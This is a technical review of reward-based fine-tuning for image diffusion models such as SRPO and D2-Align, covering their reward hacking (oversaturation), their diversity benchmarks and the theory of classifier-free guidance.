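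Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, 125 from each of the benchmark's four categories. Five annotators rated the images for each prompt as "Excellent", "Good", "Pass" or "Fail". The table gives the percentage of "Excellent" ratings. GenEval is an automatic benchmark that tests whether images contain the objects, numbers, colours and positions named in the prompt.

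| Method | HPSv2.1 reward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
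| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

All four methods that trained on the plain reward raised HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward scores, but their overall ratings fell below those of untrained FLUX. SRPO's ratings rose sharply while its HPSv2.1 reward stayed the same. The unchanged reward fits the definition of the relative reward, which does not increase when the plain reward rises equally under both descriptions.

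The same algebra suggested that the generator might follow its prompts less closely, but this barely happened. SRPO's GenEval score fell from 0.678 to 0.665, about as much as Direct-Align's and far less than DanceGRPO's. The training run was short, however, and a longer one might lower the score further.

The most informative comparison is with Direct-Align, which uses the same generator, reward model, prompts and recovery formula as SRPO. The recovery formula therefore can't explain why realism rose from 5.9% with Direct-Align to 38.9% with SRPO. SRPO adds control words, the unwanted description and the inversion branch all at once, and the table has no run on the wanted description alone. Such a run would show how much of the gain came from asking for realism and how much from the subtraction.

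The SRPO run was also shorter, taking 10 minutes on 32 GPUs, while Direct-Align used three times as much computation. A shorter run leaves less time for reward hacking, which favours SRPO. But stopping early can't by itself explain why SRPO did so much better than the untrained generator.

The rating rules probably enlarged the differences. For realism, annotators compared an image with the other methods' images and lowered its rating by one level for each fault. The faults included deformed objects, as well as the oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and overly simple textures that SRPO was designed to reduce. An overall "Excellent" required an "Excellent" on every dimension, so an image with one small fault counted as a failure in these percentages. A method that removed common small faults could therefore gain a great deal.

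Shen and colleagues also measured the contrast between "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" with HPSv2.1 itself. It rose from 0.463 for FLUX to 0.505 for SRPO, the highest value of any method, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 0.414. They describe this measure as a difference between rewards, but it is larger than the plain rewards of about 0.29, so it was probably rescaled.

If words such as "Realistic photo" can steer the reward, adding them to the prompt might work as well as training. Shen and colleagues tested this on 200 photo prompts. FLUX trained on the contrast with SRPO produced clearly better results without added words than untrained FLUX did with words about realism added to each prompt.

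### An outside test of realism

*RealGen* (2025) proposes a competing method that rewards a generator when detectors of AI-generated images classify its output as real. It compares SRPO with other generators on captions from 1,000 real photographs. When asked to look for common artifacts, GPT-5 gave SRPO's images a realism score of 81.3, compared with 43.0 for FLUX.1-dev. In forced choices between a generated image and a real one, GPT-5 picked SRPO's image as more realistic 40.7% of the time and FLUX.1-dev's 12.6%. Effort, a detector that RealGen didn't use for training, also rated SRPO's images more likely to be real (24.7 against 14.9).

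These results support the gain in realism with different prompts and judges. *RealGen* also reports that training FLUX.1-dev on plain HPSv2.1 lowered the GPT-5 realism score to 39.0 and the Effort score to 11.5, although the win rate against real images rose to 19.1%. That training used GRPO, so it isn't a controlled comparison with SRPO, but the result agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that the plain reward does little for realism.

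On these captions, however, SRPO had lower rewards than FLUX.1-dev. HPSv2.1 fell from 31.2 to 29.7 (on a scale 100 times larger than in the table above), and HPSv3, whose training data include real photographs, fell from 13.6 to 12.4. The reward models may score realistic images too low, or SRPO may have lost some other quality that people like. Either is possible because training on a relative reward doesn't prevent the plain reward from falling.

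Shen and colleagues report that SRPO beat FLUX.1 Krea, another version of FLUX tuned for a more natural look, on HPDv2 prompts. *RealGen* finds them closer, with SRPO slightly ahead against real images (40.7% to 37.6%) and Krea slightly ahead against other generators (66.4% to 64.3%). Newer gradient methods are harder to compare with SRPO. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) compares ReFL, DRaFT-LV and two later methods on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, but does not list SRPO as a baseline.

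### Which parts matter

To find where reward hacking arises, Shen and colleagues trained Direct-Align on plain PickScore without the late-step discount, in three separate runs covering the noisiest 25% of the process, the last 25%, and all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and, if any was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, marked the worst as hacked. Training on late steps produced significantly more hacking, and training on all steps still produced a considerable amount. This supports avoiding late steps, but annotators marked only the worst image for each prompt, so early training may cause some hacking too.

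Removing either part of Direct-Align also made the results worse. Removing early-step training made the method resemble ReFL, and images became less realistic and more prone to oversaturation and artifacts. Without the discount on late steps, colours became oversaturated and textures unnatural.

Replacing inversion with plain subtraction had a much smaller effect. Realism and texture complexity were slightly lower, but the results remained competitive, as expected if the two versions have nearly the same gradient. So methods without an inversion step, including policy-gradient methods, might also be able to use the relative reward.

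The evidence against combining several reward models is thinner. Shen and colleagues compared SRPO with a combination of reward models on the prompt "A young girl riding a gray wolf in a dark forest", using Direct-Align for both. In their images, the combination trades one reward model's effect against the other's, while SRPO adds texture without obvious reward hacking. The comparison illustrates their argument but doesn't show how often it holds.

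SRPO also improved realism and detail with PickScore and ordinary CLIP as reward models, though the gain was limited with CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences. Training was faster and more stable with PickScore than with HPSv2.1, and visual quality was similar. This is somewhat surprising because, according to the code notes, the control words may suit PickScore less well. A poor match between control words and reward model may matter little for broad qualities such as realism but more for specific styles.

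The version for reward models without text input also showed less reward hacking than Direct-Align on the plain reward from Aesthetic Predictor 2.5. Its noised copy can only counteract qualities that survive light noise, so developers can't use it to choose a style as they can with control words.

### Does the negative term make a KL penalty unnecessary?

Shen and colleagues claim that SRPO avoids reward hacking and needs no KL penalty. They argue that GRPO often needs the penalty to prevent over-optimisation, whereas SRPO's negative gradient already constrains training. Dropping the penalty helps in practice because computing it normally requires keeping a reference model, which is demanding for a model as large as FLUX.1-dev, with its 12 billion parameters.

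The KL penalty grows whenever the generator's distribution moves away from the reference model's, in any direction, but the negative reward depends only on the image and the unwanted description. If training makes every face alike without changing the difference between the two rewards, the negative reward does not prevent this.

Without a KL penalty, the optimum for each prompt is still a single image, though the negative term may make that image better. The negative term can therefore replace a KL penalty to protect against shared bias, but not to preserve variety.

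The experiments don't show how much the negative term limits drift, because SRPO also limits it in other ways. Its main run lasted only 10 minutes, the recommended learning rates are low (between 0.00001 and 0.000001), and the discount weakens training on late steps. Run length alone can matter a great deal. *GARDO* (2025), which proposes another remedy for reward hacking, trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO and saw image quality fall as training continued. Shen and colleagues don't report a fair test, which would run SRPO for much longer, with and without a KL penalty.

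Direct-Align may also limit the generator's drift. Shen and colleagues noticed that it behaves partly like supervised fine-tuning, in that the generator learns to fit the training images. The second-order terms described above may explain this, because raising the reward also reduces the network's prediction error on those images. When the images come from the generator, fitting them would slow its drift. But the generator keeps making new images as it changes, so this anchor moves with it, unlike the fixed reference model in a KL penalty.

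The code notes contain some direct evidence that the negative term matters. Shen and colleagues advise developers who reimplement SRPO to switch off the inversion branch first and check for reward hacking. If hacking appears, the implementation is probably correct. They evidently expect the branch to reduce hacking substantially.

The SRPO results table has no measure of variety among images from the same prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses known noise to recover images, tests SRPO's diversity separately.

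Tencent combined SRPO's negative term with other training methods in its own 80-billion-parameter image generator. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), it applied SRPO late in training, after supervised fine-tuning and two other kinds of preference training. In the same final stage, it also used Reward Distribution Alignment, which reduces the generator's divergence from a high-reward distribution. The report credits the two methods jointly with improving realism and clarity, so it doesn't show how much SRPO contributed by itself.

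### Balancing the reward and the penalty

In their code repository, Tencent-Hunyuan/SRPO, Shen and colleagues recommend training on early to middle timesteps. Training on steps that are too late encourages colour-based reward hacking, while training on steps that are too early, with σ_t above 0.99, distorts the image's structure. The distortion may occur because the recovery formula divides by α_t, which is close to zero when an image is almost pure noise. With Δσ = 0.025, the factor Δσ/α_t is 0.5 at 95% noise, 2.5 at 99% and 25 at 99.9%.

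Two further settings control the strength of the branches:

discount_inv = [a, b]
discount_denoise = [c, d]

The notes recommend setting *c* slightly above *b* if early training damages the layout, and *a* slightly above *d* if colours are oversaturated. They don't define which end of each pair applies to which timestep, but the advice makes sense if the pairs run in opposite directions. In that case, *c* and *b* are the strengths of the reward and the penalty at early steps, and *d* and *a* are their strengths at late steps.

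| Stage | Problem | Suggested balance | Effect on what both descriptions share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Damaged layout | Reward slightly stronger (c > b) | Small positive weight |
| Late steps | Oversaturated colour | Penalty slightly stronger (a > d) | Small negative weight |

The last column follows from the reward algebra, in which the shared part of the two descriptions has a weight equal to the reward's strength minus the penalty's. While the generator settles the layout, the reward's strength c exceeds the penalty's strength b, so the generator gets a little credit for matching the prompt. This may help explain why prompt following held up in the GenEval test. At late steps, the penalty's strength a exceeds the reward's strength d, so saturation that raises both rewards lowers the total. On this reading, SRPO can go beyond cancelling the colour bias and push the generator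 in the opposite direction at these steps.

Too strong a penalty should also cause problems, such as dull colour or, at early steps, a broken layout. According to the notes, the current settings work for most of Tencent's in-house models. Developers using another generator or reward model may have to retune the penalty, so the absence of reward hacking in the FLUX experiment depends partly on tuning.

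### Real photographs and Qwen-Image

Direct-Align needs an image to add noise to, but the generator doesn't have to make that image. Shen and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs and report another significant improvement in realism. On their project page, they say fewer than 1,500 photographs were enough to train FLUX.1-dev. The published model is the version trained on generated images, so its ratings don't include this gain.

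Training on photographs makes the results harder to explain. If Direct-Align partly fits its training images, photographs would make the generator more realistic even with a weak reward. Shen and colleagues therefore tested training on photographs with plain CLIP as the reward, as well as with PickScore and HPSv2.1. They conclude that this version combines fitting the data with learning from human preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on the same photographs, without any reward, would separate the two effects more directly.

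In February 2026, Shen and colleagues released training code for Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba. The code again uses HPSv2.1. It trains on generated images by default, but a developer can start with photographs and choose the training step at which it switches to generated images. The release shows that developers can apply the procedure beyond FLUX, but the notes include no ratings or benchmark results for Qwen-Image.

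For some tasks, including image editing and rendering text, the notes suggest using Direct-Align without SRPO's relative reward, because there may not be a pair of descriptions that HPSv2.1 can reliably tell apart. "Realistic photo" and "CG Render", for example, have little to do with whether a word is misspelt or part of a photograph was changed by mistake.

### When control words fail

Shen and colleagues also used control words to make images brighter or darker and to move FLUX's output towards comics and concept art. To measure control over style, they put a style word in front of 200 photo prompts and generated images from them with the model before and after training. Annotators chose the image that followed the style better and used overall aesthetics to break ties. Training improved some styles but not all.

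"Cyberpunk" was the clearest failure. Training made the images more realistic and atmospheric but added grid-like artifacts, and most ratings were about the same as for untrained FLUX. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the word's rarity. If HPSv2.1 has only a vague representation of the style, the direction from the unwanted description to "Cyberpunk" may include visual patterns that have little to do with the style. Subtraction can't remove those patterns because the unwanted description doesn't share them.

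After training with "Renaissance", the style appeared properly only when the user also put a style word in the prompt. This may be because the generator rarely produced such images during training, so the reward had few examples to reinforce. Shen and colleagues found that adding the style to the training prompts made fine-tuning more efficient, because more of the generated images then had that style.

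For control words that the reward model doesn't recognize or misinterprets, they suggest training a vision-language reward model to respond to control words, or replacing hand-picked words with learned tokens.

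## Learning which direction to penalise

Directional Decoupling Alignment (D2-Align) replaces SRPO's control words with a learned vector. Chubin Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Alibaba describe the method in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it to prevent what they call preference mode collapse, in which a generator converges on the few kinds of image that its reward model scores too highly, so that faces, styles and lighting start to look alike.

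Chen and colleagues began with an observation much like the one behind SRPO. HPSv2.1 gave a high reward to an oily, over-rendered image made from a prompt for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward and brought it closer to human judgement. But finding such words by hand is slow, and there may be no word for the correction a reward model needs. They therefore search for a direction in the reward model's vector space.

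### Two stages of training

Let e be the prompt's text vector, with length 1, and let b be a learnable vector that is the same for every prompt. D2-Align adds b to e, subtracts b from e, and scales both results to length 1:

e+ = (e + b) / |e + b|
e− = (e − b) / |e − b|

It then starts at e− and moves past e+:

e_guided = e− + ω (e+ − e−), with ω > 1

The guided reward is the cosine similarity between the image vector and e_guided.

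Stage 1 keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only b. At each step, FLUX.1-dev makes an image from a prompt, and the training code adds known noise to it. The network then takes one denoising step, and the code uses the stored noise to remove what remains, as in Direct-Align. The optimiser changes b to raise the guided reward of the recovered image. After 3,000 steps, stage 2 keeps b fixed and trains the generator on the same guided reward for 20 steps.

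Chen and colleagues say this is faster than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which needed more than 250 steps to reach a similar level. Their step count evidently leaves out stage 1, which also generates an image at every step, although developers can reuse b once they have it.

### How the formula relates to SRPO

Rearranging the guided vector gives

e_guided = (1 − ω) e− + ω e+

This is SRPO's guidance-like reward with k replaced by ω, the wanted description C1 by e+, and the unwanted description C2 by e−. Chen and colleagues cite classifier-free guidance and earlier work on learned negative embeddings as inspirations.

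The two descriptions in SRPO can differ in any way that the control words allow, but e+ and e− lie on opposite sides of the original prompt. Without the scaling to length 1, the formula reduces to

e_guided = (e − b) + 2ωb = e + (2ω − 1) b

At ω = 1.5, the setting Chen and colleagues use, this is e + 2b, and the reward becomes f(x) · e + 2 f(x) · b. The first term is the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward at full weight. D2-Align adds a second reward for some visual quality, which cancels a bias in the first term only if b happens to oppose it. For example, if saturation has a weight of 0.4 in every prompt's text vector, a value of −0.2 in that coordinate of b removes the bias exactly.

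Since b is the same for every prompt, it can't correct a bias that changes with the prompt, such as a preference for male faces in some occupations and female faces in others. But the reward still measures how well the image matches the user's prompt, which SRPO's plain difference largely subtracts out.

Scaling changes little if b is perpendicular to e, because both divisions then use the same length and cosine similarity ignores the length of the result. But a long b still reduces the prompt's weight. For example, if e and b both have length 1, e + 2b has length √5, so the prompt's weight falls from 1 to about 0.45.

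### What the first stage can learn

Chen and colleagues explain that b suppresses rewards inflated by the reward model's biases. The stage 1 objective seems to do the opposite. In their example, the word "realistic" improved the reward by lowering it for an oily image, whereas stage 1 optimises b to raise the reward of images that FLUX already makes. If those images are oily, the resulting b could favour oiliness.

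A short calculation shows when the method could still work. Let m be the average vector of FLUX's images for a prompt. When b is small, their guided reward rises fastest if b points along

m − (m · e) e

averaged over prompts. This is the part of the images' average vector that the text vector lacks. Suppose the coordinates again stand for realism, saturation and match with the prompt, and let

e = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
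m = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The direction is then (0.6, −0.38, 0.29). It penalises saturation, which nobody identified as a bias, because the text vector gives saturation more weight than the images do. If stage 2 starts to make images more saturated, b removes some of their reward.

The result changes if the generator's images are already saturated. With m = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the direction is (0, 0.22, −0.17), which rewards even more saturation and penalises prompt matching. So b should keep the generator close to its untrained state. It should restrain biases that would change the generator's usual images, but not faults those images already have. Smooth skin and an oily sheen may be such faults, since *RealGen* lists both as common in images from advanced generators, including FLUX.1 Pro.

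This anchor is weaker than a KL penalty because it pulls towards an average image vector but doesn't keep images spread out around that average. Part of b may also have no effect on stage 2. CLIP models tend to place images and texts in separate regions of their vector space, and b can raise the reward just by moving the text vector across the gap between them, which would add nearly the same amount to every image's reward.

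### Measuring collapse

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure lost variety. It has 3,200 prompts divided equally between identity, style, layout and tone, with a separate measure for each category. The prompts specify particular attributes to test whether the generator can produce the whole range, whereas most existing diversity tests use vague prompts and measure how much the images vary.

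- **Identity:** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of faces. Despite the name, a lower score means more varied faces.
- **Style:** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated image, the code finds the painting in a large collection that is closest in style, and then estimates how much of the collection an unlimited number of generated images would reach. Dividing this by the same estimate for real paintings gives the Artistic Style Coverage.
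- **Layout:** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector finds the objects in several images from the same prompt, and the Spatial Dispersion Index is one minus the average overlap of their positions. Counting errors can raise this index, because an object that has no counterpart in the other image reduces the overlap.
- **Tone:** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The Photographic Variance Score adds up the standard deviations of the three quantities across images.

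Only the layout measure compares images from the same prompt. The other three would not detect that a generator always gave the same image for a given prompt, as long as different prompts gave different images.

The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev and for versions trained with HPSv2.1. The column "DanceGRPO with b" comes from a separate test in which Chen and colleagues replaced DanceGRPO's reward with the guided one.

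| Measure | FLUX.1-dev, untrained | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D2-Align | DanceGRPO with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.278 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 | 0.205 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.604 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.437 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost variety on all four measures, and Flow-GRPO's style coverage fell by three quarters. In the sample images, both produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. D2-Align was at least slightly better than FLUX without fine-tuning on every measure.

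Human evaluations matched this ranking. Twenty evaluators compared sets of images for 80 templates and picked the generator that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose D2-Align 33.7% of the time, FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. In another study with 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators preferred D2-Align's image overall in 48.2% of comparisons among five generators. They chose it for detail 61.7% of the time, against 16.5% for SRPO.

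### Does the learned vector remove bias?

The DanceGRPO test is the best evidence of what b does. Adding a constant to every reward, or shrinking all differences equally, would have had no effect, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. The improvement in the table therefore means that b changed how images from the same prompt compared. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that they correct the direction of training and not just its strength.

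It is less clear that the new direction opposes HPSv2.1's biases. DanceGRPO alone raised the HPSv2.1 reward from 0.310 to 0.361, but with b it reached only 0.319, so more than 80% of the gain disappeared. Several other measures also returned almost to where they had been before training:

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 reward | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 |
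| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 6.353 |
| CLIP match with prompt | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.311 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 |

An anchor to the untrained generator would produce this pattern, but it would not explain why variety in style, layout and tone rose above FLUX's own level, so b probably does something more. One could measure how much more by stopping ordinary DanceGRPO when its HPSv2.1 reward reaches 0.319 and comparing the two generators. Replacing b with a random vector of the same length would be another useful control. Chen and colleagues report neither test. They describe b as helping "other existing methods", but of these, their supplement gives results only for DanceGRPO.

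Their other ablations mostly test settings. The correction became reliable after about 2,000 steps of stage 1. They chose ω = 1.5 because it gave the best results on HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which is an odd criterion because the method is supposed to correct HPSv2.1. They also varied ω while keeping b fixed. If they had retrained b for each ω, a change in its length could have offset much of the change in ω, because the reward depends mainly on the product (2ω − 1)b.

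The learned vector also did better than hand-picked words such as "realistic" on every metric in the comparison, and better than the uncorrected reward. This supports learning the direction from data, but it doesn't show whether D2-Align's reward is better than SRPO's, because SRPO uses a pair of descriptions and trains through separate reward and penalty branches.

### Did SRPO collapse?

Chen and colleagues list SRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO among baselines "prone to" preference mode collapse. Their DivGenBench results don't support this for SRPO when HPSv2.1 is the only reward model. SRPO improved on FLUX in identity, style and layout, and lost variety only in tone, where its score fell by 14%. Evaluators also chose it second most often for identity and style, about 23% of the time.

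The criticism rests on sample images in which SRPO failed to render well-known subjects, including Iron Man, a fault Chen and colleagues call concept forgetting. A generator with this fault can still produce varied faces and layouts.

The loss of tonal variety fits SRPO's design. Its control words describe a realistic photograph, and its penalty on late steps discourages strong colour, so prompts for neon colours may give more muted images. The gain in style coverage is more surprising, because SRPO rewards photographic realism. Finer texture may make painted surfaces more distinct, though no experiment tests this.

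SRPO's advantage was less consistent when Chen and colleagues trained with CLIP as a second reward model. SRPO still had higher style coverage than FLUX (0.198), but its faces were less varied (0.306) and its layout (0.559) and tone (0.402) scores were slightly lower. D2-Align stayed ahead of FLUX on all four measures.

The comparison with GRPO is complicated because SRPO and D2-Align ran for 20 steps and the two GRPO methods ran for 300. These step counts aren't directly comparable, since a policy-gradient step usually changes the generator less than a step that differentiates the reward, but the shorter runs may still have stopped before collapse set in. Isolating the effect of SRPO's negative term would require DivGenBench scores for Direct-Align trained on the plain reward for the same 20 steps.

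### SRPO in other groups' tests

Two more papers compared SRPO with FLUX.1-dev using automatic metrics. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) used 1,000 user prompts from the Pick-a-Pic collection to test its own method, in which a second network adjusts the generator's weights for each prompt. *RealGen* used captions of real photographs. The table lists FLUX's value before SRPO's, and scales differ between papers.

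| Measure | Shen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | *RealGen* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 or HPSv2.1 | 0.289 → 0.289 | 0.310 → 0.296 | 0.307 → 0.292 | 31.2 → 29.7 |
| PickScore | 22.67 → 23.04 | 0.240 → 0.241 | 22.26 → 22.16 | 23.59 → 23.55 |
| ImageReward | 1.115 → 1.118 | 1.670 → 1.533 | 1.023 → 0.833 | – |
| Aesthetic score | 5.87 → 6.19 | 6.42 → 6.61 | 6.18 → 6.06 | – |
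| CLIP match with prompt | – | 0.315 → 0.302 | 0.265 → 0.262 | 86.3 → 86.2 |
| GenEval | 0.678 → 0.665 | 0.663 → 0.623 | – | – |

All three outside groups found that the HPSv2 reward fell by about 5%, whereas Shen and colleagues found no change. A penalty that is stronger than the reward at late steps would encourage such a fall. ImageReward also fell in both outside tests that included it, but not in SRPO's original evaluation. The aesthetic results conflict. Xie and colleagues used an older aesthetic predictor than the other two groups, so the difference may come from the predictor as well as the prompts.

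Lower rewards don't necessarily mean worse images. *RealGen* notes that a candid snapshot can be highly realistic and still get a low preference score. Two of its detectors support SRPO's gain in realism, with scores for looking real rising from 40.9 to 64.1 and from 21.3 to 40.1. RealGen trained its own generator against these detectors, but they are a fair test of SRPO, which did not use them.

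The decline in prompt following is harder to attribute to the reward models' aesthetic biases, because GenEval tests content, not preference. Chen and colleagues found a drop three times as large as Shen and colleagues did (0.040 against 0.013), but still much smaller than the drops for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, whose scores fell to 0.522 and 0.517. D2-Align's score also fell below FLUX's, to 0.636, even though its reward keeps the original prompt.

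Xie and colleagues also measured variety within a prompt by generating 50 images per prompt. The average visual distance between images was 0.538 for FLUX, 0.466 for DanceGRPO and 0.390 for MixGRPO, another variant of GRPO. They left SRPO out of this comparison. Neither they nor *RealGen* tested D2-Align, so its results come only from the group that developed it.

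## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

SRPO's guidance-like reward and D2-Align's guided vector both take their form from classifier-free guidance (CFG), a rule for sampling from a diffusion model. Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed CFG in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as a way to get clearer but less varied images. An earlier method did this with a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images.

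### Two predictions at every step

During training, the code replaces the prompt with an empty one for a random share of the images, so a single network learns to predict noise both for images that fit a given prompt and for images in general. Ho and Salimans found that dropping the prompt 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, while 50% was consistently worse. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) later matched CFG's results on several generators without this special training.

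At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the prompt c and once with the empty prompt ∅. It then combines the two predictions:

ε_w = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

At w = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. When w is above 1, it moves past that prediction, away from the one for the empty prompt. Some papers use w for what is w − 1 here. Guidance roughly doubles the computation per step.

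Ho and Salimans tested CFG on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using class labels instead of text prompts. Strong guidance made individual images easier to recognise but made the whole set much less like real photographs. They measured the likeness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Poor images and missing variety both raise FID, so lower is better. At 64 × 64 pixels, FID was 1.80 without guidance, 1.55 at w = 1.1 and 26.2 at w = 5. The Inception score, which rises when a classifier recognises the images confidently, went from 54 without guidance to 260 at w = 5.

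### The density behind the formula

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x belongs to the prompt c is

p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)

To make images fit the prompt more clearly, one can raise this probability to a power w and multiply it by the density of images in general:

p(x) p(c|x)^w ∝ p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w)

The gradient of the log of the right-hand side is w ∇log p(x|c) + (1 − w) ∇log p(x). These gradients are scores, and the predicted noise is approximately −σ_t times the score, so multiplying the expression by −σ_t gives the CFG formula. At w = 3, if an image is twice as probable with the prompt as without it, its probability relative to other images is four times what it would be under ordinary sampling.

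With a negative prompt c−, the sampler uses the prediction for c− in place of the one for the empty prompt. The density becomes

p(x|c+)^w p(x|c−)^(1−w) = p(x|c+) [ p(x|c+) / p(x|c−) ]^(w−1)

where c+ is the user's ordinary prompt. This favours images that are much more probable under the wanted description than under the unwanted one.

The second density doesn't always exist. Images in general include those that fit the prompt, so p(x) is at least p(c) p(x|c), and the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) can't exceed 1/p(c). The ratio of p(x|c+) to p(x|c−) has no such limit. Suppose x is a single number with mean zero, and its variance is 2 under the wanted description and 1 under the unwanted one. The combined density then has a variance of 2/(2 − w), which becomes infinite at w = 2. For larger weights, the formula keeps increasing away from zero, so no probability distribution matches it. *Dynamic Negative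 Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for a closely related formula.

### Why the sampler misses this density

Even when the density exists, CFG doesn't generally sample from it. A diffusion sampler needs the score of the target distribution at every noise level, and adding noise blurs the density. The correct procedure would multiply the two powers and then blur the product. CFG instead combines the scores of two already blurred densities, which gives a different result.

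Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work through a case with exact scores. Let x be a number with variance 2 in general and variance 1 under the prompt, with mean zero in both cases. The intended density then has variance 2/(w + 1), which is 0.5 at w = 3. After adding noise of variance 1, it should have variance 1.5. But the score that CFG uses at this noise level belongs to a distribution with variance

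1 / (3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2

so it pulls samples too strongly towards the centre. The effect builds up over the whole sampling process. The table gives the final variance for a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, and for a deterministic one, calculated from Bradley and Nakkiran's formulas.

| Weight w | Intended variance | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
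| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Without guidance, the two samplers give matching results, but at w = 10 the deterministic sampler's outputs have almost no variety. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers often give similar images in practice, and they leave the reason as an open question.

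For the stochastic sampler, they also show what CFG does instead. Let s_c and s_∅ be the scores with and without the prompt. Doubling the guided score gives

2 [w s_c + (1 − w) s_∅] = s_c + [(2w − 1) s_c + (2 − 2w) s_∅]

The first term on the right is an ordinary denoising step for the prompt. The bracket is the guided score for a larger weight, 2w − 1, and it acts as a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample up the gradient of a log density while adding noise. Enough of these steps at one noise level would bring the sample to the combined density for that level. CFG takes only one step before the noise level changes, so the sample doesn't reach that density.

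Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that the error can also change where samples end up. In their example, the data consist of two classes that occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the wanted interval belongs to the wanted class, so p(c|x) is 1 there. Raising it to a power changes nothing, so the intended density is the same for every w ≥ 1. But as w grows, guided samples crowd towards the end of the interval furthest from the other class.

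This happens because the noisy versions of the two classes overlap, so guidance pushes samples away from the other class. Samples first swing beyond the wanted interval and then return to it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that any error in the learned scores, however small, can prevent this return if the guidance weight is large enough. They suggest using the largest weight at which samples don't swing out and back.

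If guidance misses its target even with perfect scores, its success with images needs another explanation. Bradley and Nakkiran suggest that the distorted distribution may look better to people than the training data, which include many cluttered pictures from the web, or that guidance may reduce the effect of the network's errors. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the second explanation. Training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any training image, so the model also covers rare kinds of image that it can't draw well. The prediction for the empty prompt is worse still, because it has to cover every kind of image. For EDM2-S, a small ImageNet generator, FID was 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. Guidance moves the sample away from this weaker prediction, and therefore also away from badly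 drawn images.

### Where the excess colour comes from

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colours. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced this to one part of the guidance step. They first convert each noise prediction into an estimate D of the finished image. In these terms, CFG is

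D_w = D_c + (w − 1) Δ, with Δ = D_c − D_∅

They then split Δ into a part parallel to D_c and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part only scales the image. If it is 5% as long as D_c, for example, then at w = 5 it multiplies every value by 1.2, which strengthens contrast and colour. In their sample images, guidance with only the parallel part raised saturation but barely improved quality, while guidance with only the perpendicular part improved quality without oversaturating the colours.

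Their remedy, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the parallel part, limits the length of Δ, and subtracts some of the earlier steps' push. The table compares it with CFG at the same weight. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images appears in the generated ones, and saturation is averaged over all pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator and weight | FID, CFG → APG | Recall, CFG → APG | Saturation, CFG → APG |
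|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, w = 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
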